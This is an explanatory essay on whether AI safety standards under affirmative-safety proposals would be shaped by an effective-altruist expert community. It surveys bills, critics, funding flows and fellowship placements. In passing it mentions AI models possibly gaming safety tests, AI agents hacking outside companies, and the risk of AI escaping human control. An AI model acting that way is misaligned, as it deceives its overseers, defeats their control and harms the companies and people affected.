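# The charge that AI safety standards would be written by an ideologically committed expert community

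## What does the charge say?

An affirmative safety requirement is a rule under which the developer of an AI model must show that the model is safe enough before going ahead with it. Most proposals would apply the rule to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By contrast, a company can release most software when it likes, and anyone who wants it withdrawn has to show that it causes harm. Researchers have developed versions of the idea since 2023, and by December 2026 members of the US Congress had drafted bills that contain parts of it.

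Trump administration officials and critics of the AI industry, among others, object to the people who would apply these proposals. They expect the job of deciding what "safe enough" means to go to a small circle of experts who share beliefs, donors and workplaces, and they expect those experts to decide which models pass based on their own beliefs or interests.

### How the requirement would work

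Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed that governments prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer offers affirmative evidence of safety. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed that a regulator list the kinds of harm that matter and set a risk threshold for each, meaning the highest risk at which a model still counts as safe enough. The developer would then present evidence that its activities stay below every threshold. This might include evidence about the model's behavior in tests, its internal workings, and its training. Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting.

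One reason to place the burden on developers is that they hold most of the information. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this point from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case between New Zealand and France and applies it to companies that put AI products on the market.

Wasil and colleagues offered sample thresholds, which they present only as illustrations. They put the acceptable chance at 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that create a major global security risk and for AI systems escaping human control, and at 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The numbers have no time period, so a regulator who adopted one would still have to say whether it meant a chance per year, per model or over a model's whole life.

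Their main comparison is with nuclear power, where a US reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this from records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. No comparable estimate exists for frontier models. Testers can measure particular behaviours, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but the field has no agreed measure of a model's overall safety. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

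Applying the requirement therefore takes two judgements. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a task that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives to state actors. Someone also has to decide whether the evidence puts a model below that threshold. Without settled methods, this second judgement depends a good deal on what the expert already believed, even though it looks purely technical. An expert who thinks advanced AI will probably escape control unless someone prevents it will require much stronger test results than one who finds that scenario far-fetched, and both may be competent and honest. Writing an exact threshold into a statute would not remove this difference.

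The bills in Congress leave much of this open. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act would make models meet safety standards that the government sets, and would place government evaluators inside the companies.
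- The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release.
- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators licensed or recognised by the government to check AI developers. In the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), an Under Secretary licenses and oversees them.

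The July 2026 text of that bill, in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), precisely defines the size of a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It is much less precise about how well a developer must guard against one, for which it uses the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Republican Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, described the aim even more loosely in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which would require someone to judge whether they had.

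### The people who might define "safe enough"

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many effective altruists now prioritize catastrophic risk from AI, and some work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A 2024 survey found that about 70% of the movement leans left, which makes it an easy target for a Republican administration.

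The AI safety community is the looser set of researchers, evaluators, funders and policy staff who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. It overlaps with EA, but a person can belong to only one of them. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

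The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests AI models for the British government. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its current name in 2026.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developers that test models or review the developers' safety claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit where Cotra works. Some of these groups now have embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late to catch problems that arise while the company is still developing the model or using it internally.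 The choice of evaluators matters in practice even without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. A law that demands proof of safety leaves the criterion of safety to experts.
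2. The experts available for the work come from one community.
3. That community is committed to a particular view about AI risk, namely that catastrophe is likely enough to justify holding AI back.
4. The criterion will therefore reflect the commitment.
5. Developers will be unable to meet the criterion, and the requirement will work as a ban.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. For the claim that the law leaves the criterion to experts, the evidence comes from bill texts and the procedures that agencies adopt under them. Legislators could write thresholds themselves or require a minister to sign them, but so far they have mostly been vague. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks on letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to a summary by the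 Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), Reuters could not immediately establish what would count as "reasonable".

One can partly check whether the experts come from one community by listing the people on a panel and looking up their past employers and grants. It is harder to tell whether anyone else could do the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. It also reports that companies and safety officials answer that AI research has always been a small and close-knit field. Who campaigns for regulation doesn't settle the point, because other people would write the tests. In September 2026, for example, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, none of them obviously part of EA, signed a letter asking the Senate for binding standards set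 by government, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026).

Surveys can show how far AI safety researchers agree, but agreement alone is weak evidence of ideological commitment. Geologists agree about plate tectonics, and their agreement isn't considered ideological. For the charge to be true, researchers would have to hold views that they would keep despite contrary evidence. An investigator could test for this by checking whether researchers have changed their estimates in response to new results, and in which direction.

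The claim that experts' commitments shape the standards they write can be tested by experiment. An agency could give the same safety case to panels chosen in different ways and compare their verdicts. The evaluators' past reports allow a rougher check, because never clearing a model would fit the critics' prediction and often clearing models would not.

The last step, from criterion to ban, has some support from Miotti and Wasil, who want the requirement but concede that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If they are right, a strict requirement would stop development no matter who sat on the panel or what they believed. That is a serious objection to the requirement, but it does little to support the charge about experts, which depends on the choice of experts changing the result.

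### An ideological version and a commercial version

The charge takes two forms, which people often make together. In the ideological form, critics claim that the experts' beliefs would lead them to write standards that are too strict. A typical example is *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship. It describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who are using government ties and media pressure to make themselves overseers of AI.

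The commercial version of the charge is that evaluators have financial and personal ties to the companies they evaluate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities start up the supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives an invented example. A man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. Their father has also been asked to invest in the company. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. According to the charge, evaluators in his position would be too lenient towards the company, and might also favour it indirectly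 by backing requirements it can afford but its smaller rivals cannot.

The ideological version of the charge predicts that experts will reject models that are safe enough, while the commercial version predicts that they will pass models from friendly companies that are too dangerous. A harsh report by METR on a company to which its staff have close ties would count against the commercial version, and a string of mild reports on such companies would count against the ideological one. Neither would be conclusive, because a mild report may be correct, and only later events or better tests can show whether a report was wrong.

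The point about rivals means that strict standards could fit either version of the charge. They would fit the ideological version if they were equally strict towards every developer, and the commercial version if the strictness fell mainly on the rivals of friendly companies. So a critic has to look at who bears the burden as well as how heavy it is.

Curi reports that critics single out some of the same evaluators for closeness to EA and for closeness to the companies they would police. Both versions of the charge could be true of the same person, who might be severe about AI in general but lenient toward one favoured laboratory. However, a critic who claims both should say in advance which tie will have more influence in which kind of case. Otherwise any verdict, harsh or mild, will seem to confirm the charge.

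### Where a claim comes from, and whether anyone can check it

A common reply to the whole charge is that it attacks people instead of arguments. The reply is sometimes right. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without looking at the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. Suppose a researcher on a Coefficient Giving grant reports that a model gives usable help with making a pathogen. The grant has no bearing on whether the model does so, and once another laboratory has repeated the test, the researcher's funding no longer matters.

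Other judgements are hard to check. When an evaluator concludes from confidential documents and long experience that the remaining risk is acceptable, outsiders can rely on little except the evaluator's word. How much they should trust it depends on how likely the evaluator would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose an evaluator with no stake in the company calls a safe model safe nine times in ten, and a dangerous model safe one time in ten. A listener who began at even odds and hears "safe" should now be 90% confident that the model is safe. If a stake in the company leads the evaluator to call dangerous models safe six times in ten, the same verdict should leave the listener only 60% confident, so it is not a fallacy to trust that verdict less.

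Discounting a judgement because its source has a conflict of interest does not show that the judgement is wrong. A listener who ignores a conflicted evaluator's claim that a model is safe gains no evidence that it is dangerous. Likewise, proof that an EA donor paid for every alarming forecast about AI would not be evidence that the risk is low.

The discount is easiest to justify when the stake is a job, a shareholding or a close relationship. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. A belief about AI risk is different, since every expert has one and gains nothing merely from holding it. It is closer to a stake when the expert's grants and professional standing depend on the risk being serious. METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is broad enough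 to cover both cases, since it requires staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can check more of their judgements, reach their own conclusions, and tell a hard-hitting evaluator from a friendly one. Her employer would benefit if readers trusted evaluators more, but anyone can examine her argument, and her employment is no reason to reject it. She accepts that this is only a partial remedy, because companies will insist on redactions to protect their intellectual property and outsiders will still have to trust that evaluators are not lying about what they saw.

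## Who makes the charge, and what do they want instead?

The people who make the charge want different things from AI policy. Some oppose regulation and would accept only light or voluntary rules. Others want strong rules, but written by different experts and aimed at harms that AI already causes. A smaller camp wants to stop the most advanced AI and thinks effective altruists are too close to the AI companies to do it. A critic's aims show which premises the critic needs and whether a different panel of experts would satisfy the critic, but they do not make the criticism true or false.

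### Critics who oppose regulation

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the argument its best-known early form in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal liquor. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists were sincere believers in AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers were the heads of AI companies, who would profit from rules that kept out start-ups and free, open models. He expected the bootleggers to get their way, and added that many apparent Baptists earn their living by raising the alarm about AI. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all to be allowed to build AI as fast as they could, with no government protection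 from competition.

The theory combines the ideological and commercial versions of the charge, since believers argue publicly for a rule and companies then shape its details. It also offers an answer to why chief executives would ask for regulations that could cripple their own companies. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Donald Trump raised this question in September 2026.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to EA, thinks the bootlegger story is plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate.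 This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to shut out competitors, though he might still favour rules that happen to suit Anthropic. The same history gives some support to the ideological version of the charge, because one of the people in the 2013 debate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings drew many of today's prominent AI safety researchers into the field.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, focused more on the donors. In 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or moratoriums. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to EA, who had given a total of more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI.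 Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as a sign that "propaganda money" had changed the American debate.

Neither number establishes Sacks's claim. The $1 billion covers research as well as advocacy, so only part of it went to advocacy. China and the United States differ in many ways besides the grants their think tanks receive, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of the grants. Evidence for the claim would be a change in opinion after the grants were made, for instance among people who had read or watched what they paid for.

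Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that it supports nonpartisan work on those risks. The statement addresses the accusation of doom-mongering but not how the funder chooses which experts to support. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the ecosystem was more fragmented than Sacks believed. He added that most people feared cheating, bias and job loss, not the dangers the billionaires talked about.

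Public opinion has since moved closer to the billionaires' view. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. EA has far too few members to make up much of that majority, so the worry now extends well beyond the movement. The poll doesn't show where the worry came from. EA-funded groups may have spread it, but AI companies were also issuing warnings at the time, and AI agents had recently hacked into outside companies.

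The same warnings set off the administration's campaign. Several AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, and Trump answered by calling fear of an AI takeover a hoax, like the Russia investigation. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, tracing the push for AI safety to "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in its online posts. The campaign's policy argument is that regulation would let China overtake the United States.

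Allies outside government added to the case. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared EA to Lenin's vanguard, the small party of revolutionaries who claimed a special insight into the future. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published in The Free Press, Sankar (2026) accused the movement of reserving decisions about AI for itself and leaving everyone else to comply. Of the attacks that month, this comes closest to the charge about safety standards. Fox News focused on funding, and Mizell (2026) reported in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI.

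A memo by a Trump political adviser also circulated inside the White House. It claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put shrimp before families, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). It described Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the network, though both have denied being effective altruists. People's views about shrimp have no bearing on their ability to test an AI model. But the memo also mentioned that Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety, and that tie would matter if the philanthropy's grantees were judging Anthropic's models. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company was also critical, telling Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

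Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Under that approach, there would be no safety requirement, and so no need for a more balanced panel to replace the experts and define "safe enough." Actual policy is less consistent. The White House has told developers to hire external auditors, and the best-known of these belong to the community that the campaign attacks.

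Leading scientists share the worry, which makes it harder to treat as purely an EA product. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and they made their reputations long before EA took an interest in AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio took up the cause the same year. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. So a government could find many experts outside EA who take the risk seriously, though they may not have the skills to test frontier models or want to do it.

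### Critics who want other experts and other harms at the table

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI systems do to marginalised groups, attacked effective altruism's influence before Andreessen or Sacks did. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, and said it had come to drive the AI research agenda. She argued that it was speeding up a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. A 2024 survey of effective altruists, which Nolan and Forlini cite, found that 75% were white and 69% male, with an average age of 32. The survey covers the whole movement, so it is weak evidence of who would sit on a standards panel.

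The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, argues that talk of existential risk in 2023 drew attention away from harms that were already happening and from existing laws that could have dealt with them, and that it tied governments more closely to the industry. Companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, set or helped set many of the testing standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. AI Now concludes that governments had agreed to regulate "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise".

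This is almost the reverse of Sacks's complaint, since AI Now fears experts who work too comfortably with the companies, not experts who would hold them back. The institute's account of SB 1047 shows the difference. It treats the California bill, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models, as a modest measure that should have been easy to accept. Many technology companies fought the bill, Anthropic gave it only hedged support, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The episode also counts against the simple claim that talk of catastrophe serves the industry, since the companies that spoke of catastrophe in 2023 resisted a bill about it a year later.

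Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, argued with three co-authors in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that many systems already in use don't work, and that policy debates tend to assume they do. *Outsider Oversight*, another of her papers from that year, compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits will not hold AI companies to account without well-designed institutions that let outsiders take part. A panel built on her advice would look for discrimination and malfunction as well as bioweapons risks, and would need staff who know how to find them.

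The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes a similar argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that powerful AI may carry long-term risks, but they object to letting extreme hopes and fears about superintelligence steer the debate. Their priority is holding the people and companies behind today's systems accountable.

Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, is blunter about who should regulate AI. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asks readers to imagine that the United States had ignored aviation safety experts and aeronautical engineers when it regulated drones, and had instead paid new graduates and eccentric bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The real process of regulating drones was slow and dull, and dealt with drones hitting passenger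 jets or falling on people's heads.

The drone analogy works well for some AI risks and badly for others. Engineers knew how heavy drones were and how aircraft fail, so they could estimate the damage from a collision without a theory about the future of drones. Hacking by AI agents is now similar, because ordinary security engineers can study real incidents. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system that permanently escapes human control. A panel of ordinary safety engineers would have to borrow the AI safety community's research on that danger or leave the danger out, which would also be a judgement about the risk.

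Part of this criticism comes from inside the community. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Its criticism carries more weight because the outlet had reason to be gentle. According to the article, effective altruists dominate AI safety funding partly because they took the subject seriously when federal agencies and most academics did not. The field then built its own training programmes and discussion forums, and much of its research now skips formal peer review, which makes it fast but prone to groupthink. The article urges researchers to engage with people outside their circle and earn their trust. The best reply to Gebru is that EA gained its influence partly by default, and that other funders and universities could reduce it by paying for more of the work themselves.

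### Critics who want stricter limits

A third set of critics accepts that advanced AI may be catastrophic and thinks EA is doing too little to prevent it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. He wants "humanists", people who put the human future first, to take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a related complaint in *Suicidal Compassion*, which also appeared on the website AI Frontiers. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy AIs, because they want the greatest total well-being whether people or machines enjoy it.

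If Hendrycks is right, the usual ideological version of the charge is wrong about how ideology would affect the standards. A standard-setter who thought machine minds could be worth as much as human ones might tolerate a risk to humanity that most people would refuse. Few evaluators have published their views on the worth of machine minds, so outsiders can't say how many would accept that risk. It would be reasonable to ask them, since a risk threshold depends on whose losses count.

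Anthropic's IPO also gave this camp a financial argument. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former supporter of the movement, expects the company's shares to bring EA billions of dollars, and in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, says more cautiously that several of the company's leaders have had ties to the movement and that Amodei denies any current affiliation. She reports that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that employees have pledged shares worth billions. If much of that money reaches AI safety groups, their budgets will depend on the value of a company they are supposed to watch, even if every donor acts from generosity.

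Left-wing magazines have also attacked the movement's money. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that EA donations increasingly go to other effective altruists. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, writes that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it offered a justification for their wealth. Both complaints are about the rich judging themselves, and would apply whatever the grantees believed about AI.

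One reply to Williams is that some people close to the companies have criticised them anyway. Alexander lists former employees who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares vested, and warned that the company was gambling with people's lives.

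In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reads Coxon's resignation in the opposite way. He accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but argues that Coxon held it before he joined either company and that an organised network of effective altruists helped him publicise his exit. Goertzel sees effective altruists entering AI companies to sound the alarm, while Williams thinks the movement has become too comfortable inside those companies to stop them. Both can find examples, but the people who resign are the easiest to notice, and counting them doesn't show how many others stayed silent because of their shares.

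### Money on the other side

Companies and investors also spend heavily to influence AI policy. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The total overstates spending against regulation because it includes contributions from Anthropic, which has supported some AI regulation.

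The AI industry's largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the industry's super PACs aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and has received money from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary of his figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature and who lost in June.

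Other gifts went to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) relays an investigation of these donations by The Lever, a news site. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $9 million in March 2025, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million that September. Elon Musk gave $5 million, as did Tools for Humanity, a company linked to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman.

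| Sum | Source of the money | Use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion, over several years | A few EA-linked donors | Studying or reducing existential risk from AI | Roytburg, from Weiss-Blatt's count |
| More than $205 million since January 2024 | Coefficient Giving | Grants to nonprofits, universities and researchers working on advanced AI | Transformer |
| More than $180 million before the 2026 midterms | AI companies, executives and investors | Industry-affiliated super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups | Campaign Legal Center |
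| $44 million in 2025 | The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz, Tools for Humanity, and Musk | MAGA Inc. | Raw Story, from The Lever |

The rows overlap and cover different kinds of spending, so adding them up would not show which side is richer. For example, a grant for a university laboratory does not buy the same influence as an advertisement against a candidate.

The Lever links the gifts to the withdrawal of a Biden-era proposal that would have required AI companies to report regularly on their most advanced work. The Trump administration withdrew it less than three months after the Brockmans' donation. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, because Trump had scrapped Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office and would probably have dropped the proposal anyway. Donors' positions are also complicated, since Altman and Musk were among those calling for slower development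 in September 2026.

These sums weaken one popular answer to the charge, which is to let elected politicians decide what counts as safe enough. If grants can influence experts' judgement, campaign donations can influence politicians' judgement too. Voters can at least remove a politician and see some of the money in campaign records.

### Where the critics agree

Sacks, AI Now and Williams all think a small, interconnected set of people has too much influence over AI policy, which supports the premise that the experts come from one community. But they disagree about which way those experts would lean. Sacks expects standards that hold the industry back, while AI Now and Williams expect experts who go easy on it. Their combined testimony therefore doesn't show that an affirmative safety requirement would work as a ban, and AI Now's evidence, if anything, is evidence against that.

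The remedies are better evidence of motive than the donations are. A critic whose real objection is to the experts should accept the same requirement with different experts. Greenwood plainly would, since she wants ordinary safety regulators to do the job, and Raji, who proposes outside audits, probably would too. Andreessen and Trump would still object because they oppose the requirement itself, and for them the experts' ideology is an additional argument against it.

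That is a reason to doubt the critics' sincerity, but not to dismiss what they say about the experts. Polls and Nobel-level scientists can't settle the matter either, because people who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about who should test it.

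## What did reporters find about philanthropic money in Washington and London?

Much of the evidence behind these complaints dates from late 2023, when governments were writing their first policies on advanced AI. Reporters, mainly at Politico, traced money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to people who advised Congress, the White House and the British government. They established in detail who paid whom and who worked where, but found much less evidence that the money changed what any government did.

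### The Horizon fellowships

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy was then funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington.

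Several fellows worked for senators involved in writing AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Josh Hawley requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that handle technology. Photographs from a closed Senate forum that September, where senators met chief executives and researchers, show at least two fellows in the room.

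The fellows' work there is less clear. Open Philanthropy's website said they would be involved in "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip manufacturing and research. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow and the senator made the decisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the former OpenAI employee was helping with the licensing plan. Bordelon documented that a fellow worked in the office behind the proposal closest to an affirmative safety requirement, but not that the fellow wrote any of it.

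Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told Bordelon that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Horizon's funder, Open Philanthropy, said the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He said this was true even at the start, when Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

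One document is hard to reconcile with these denials. According to Bordelon, Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the programme was open to people who shared the funder's concern with global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. In the same document, Open Philanthropy praised "ideological diversity" and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the programme no longer had this language by the time Bordelon looked.

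Zwetsloot also did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) later reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Horizon may have been legally separate by then, but it still depended heavily on the couple's money.

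A fellowship can lean one way even if nobody screens applicants for their views, because people who already worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to hear of it and apply. A survey of the fellows would show how far this happened, but the little evidence available suggests some variety. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about effective altruism and about restricting chip exports. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited from the programme. It is hard to call Horizon partisan given these placements, though fellows working with both parties could still share a view about AI.

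The Examiner's article was mostly about export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Horizon had published profiles of two fellows who worked on them, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. Both received offers to stay in government. Republican senator Jim Banks also hosted a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The article acknowledges that national security hawks want export controls for their own reasons, so a senator could easily have sponsored such a bill without Horizon's help.

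The ethics experts Bordelon interviewed objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows had done. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He described the programme as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy advisers through a foundation that was separate only in name.

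Stretton's description fits only if Open Philanthropy counts as part of the industry. It did have ties to the industry. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Levine replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funder or its grantees.

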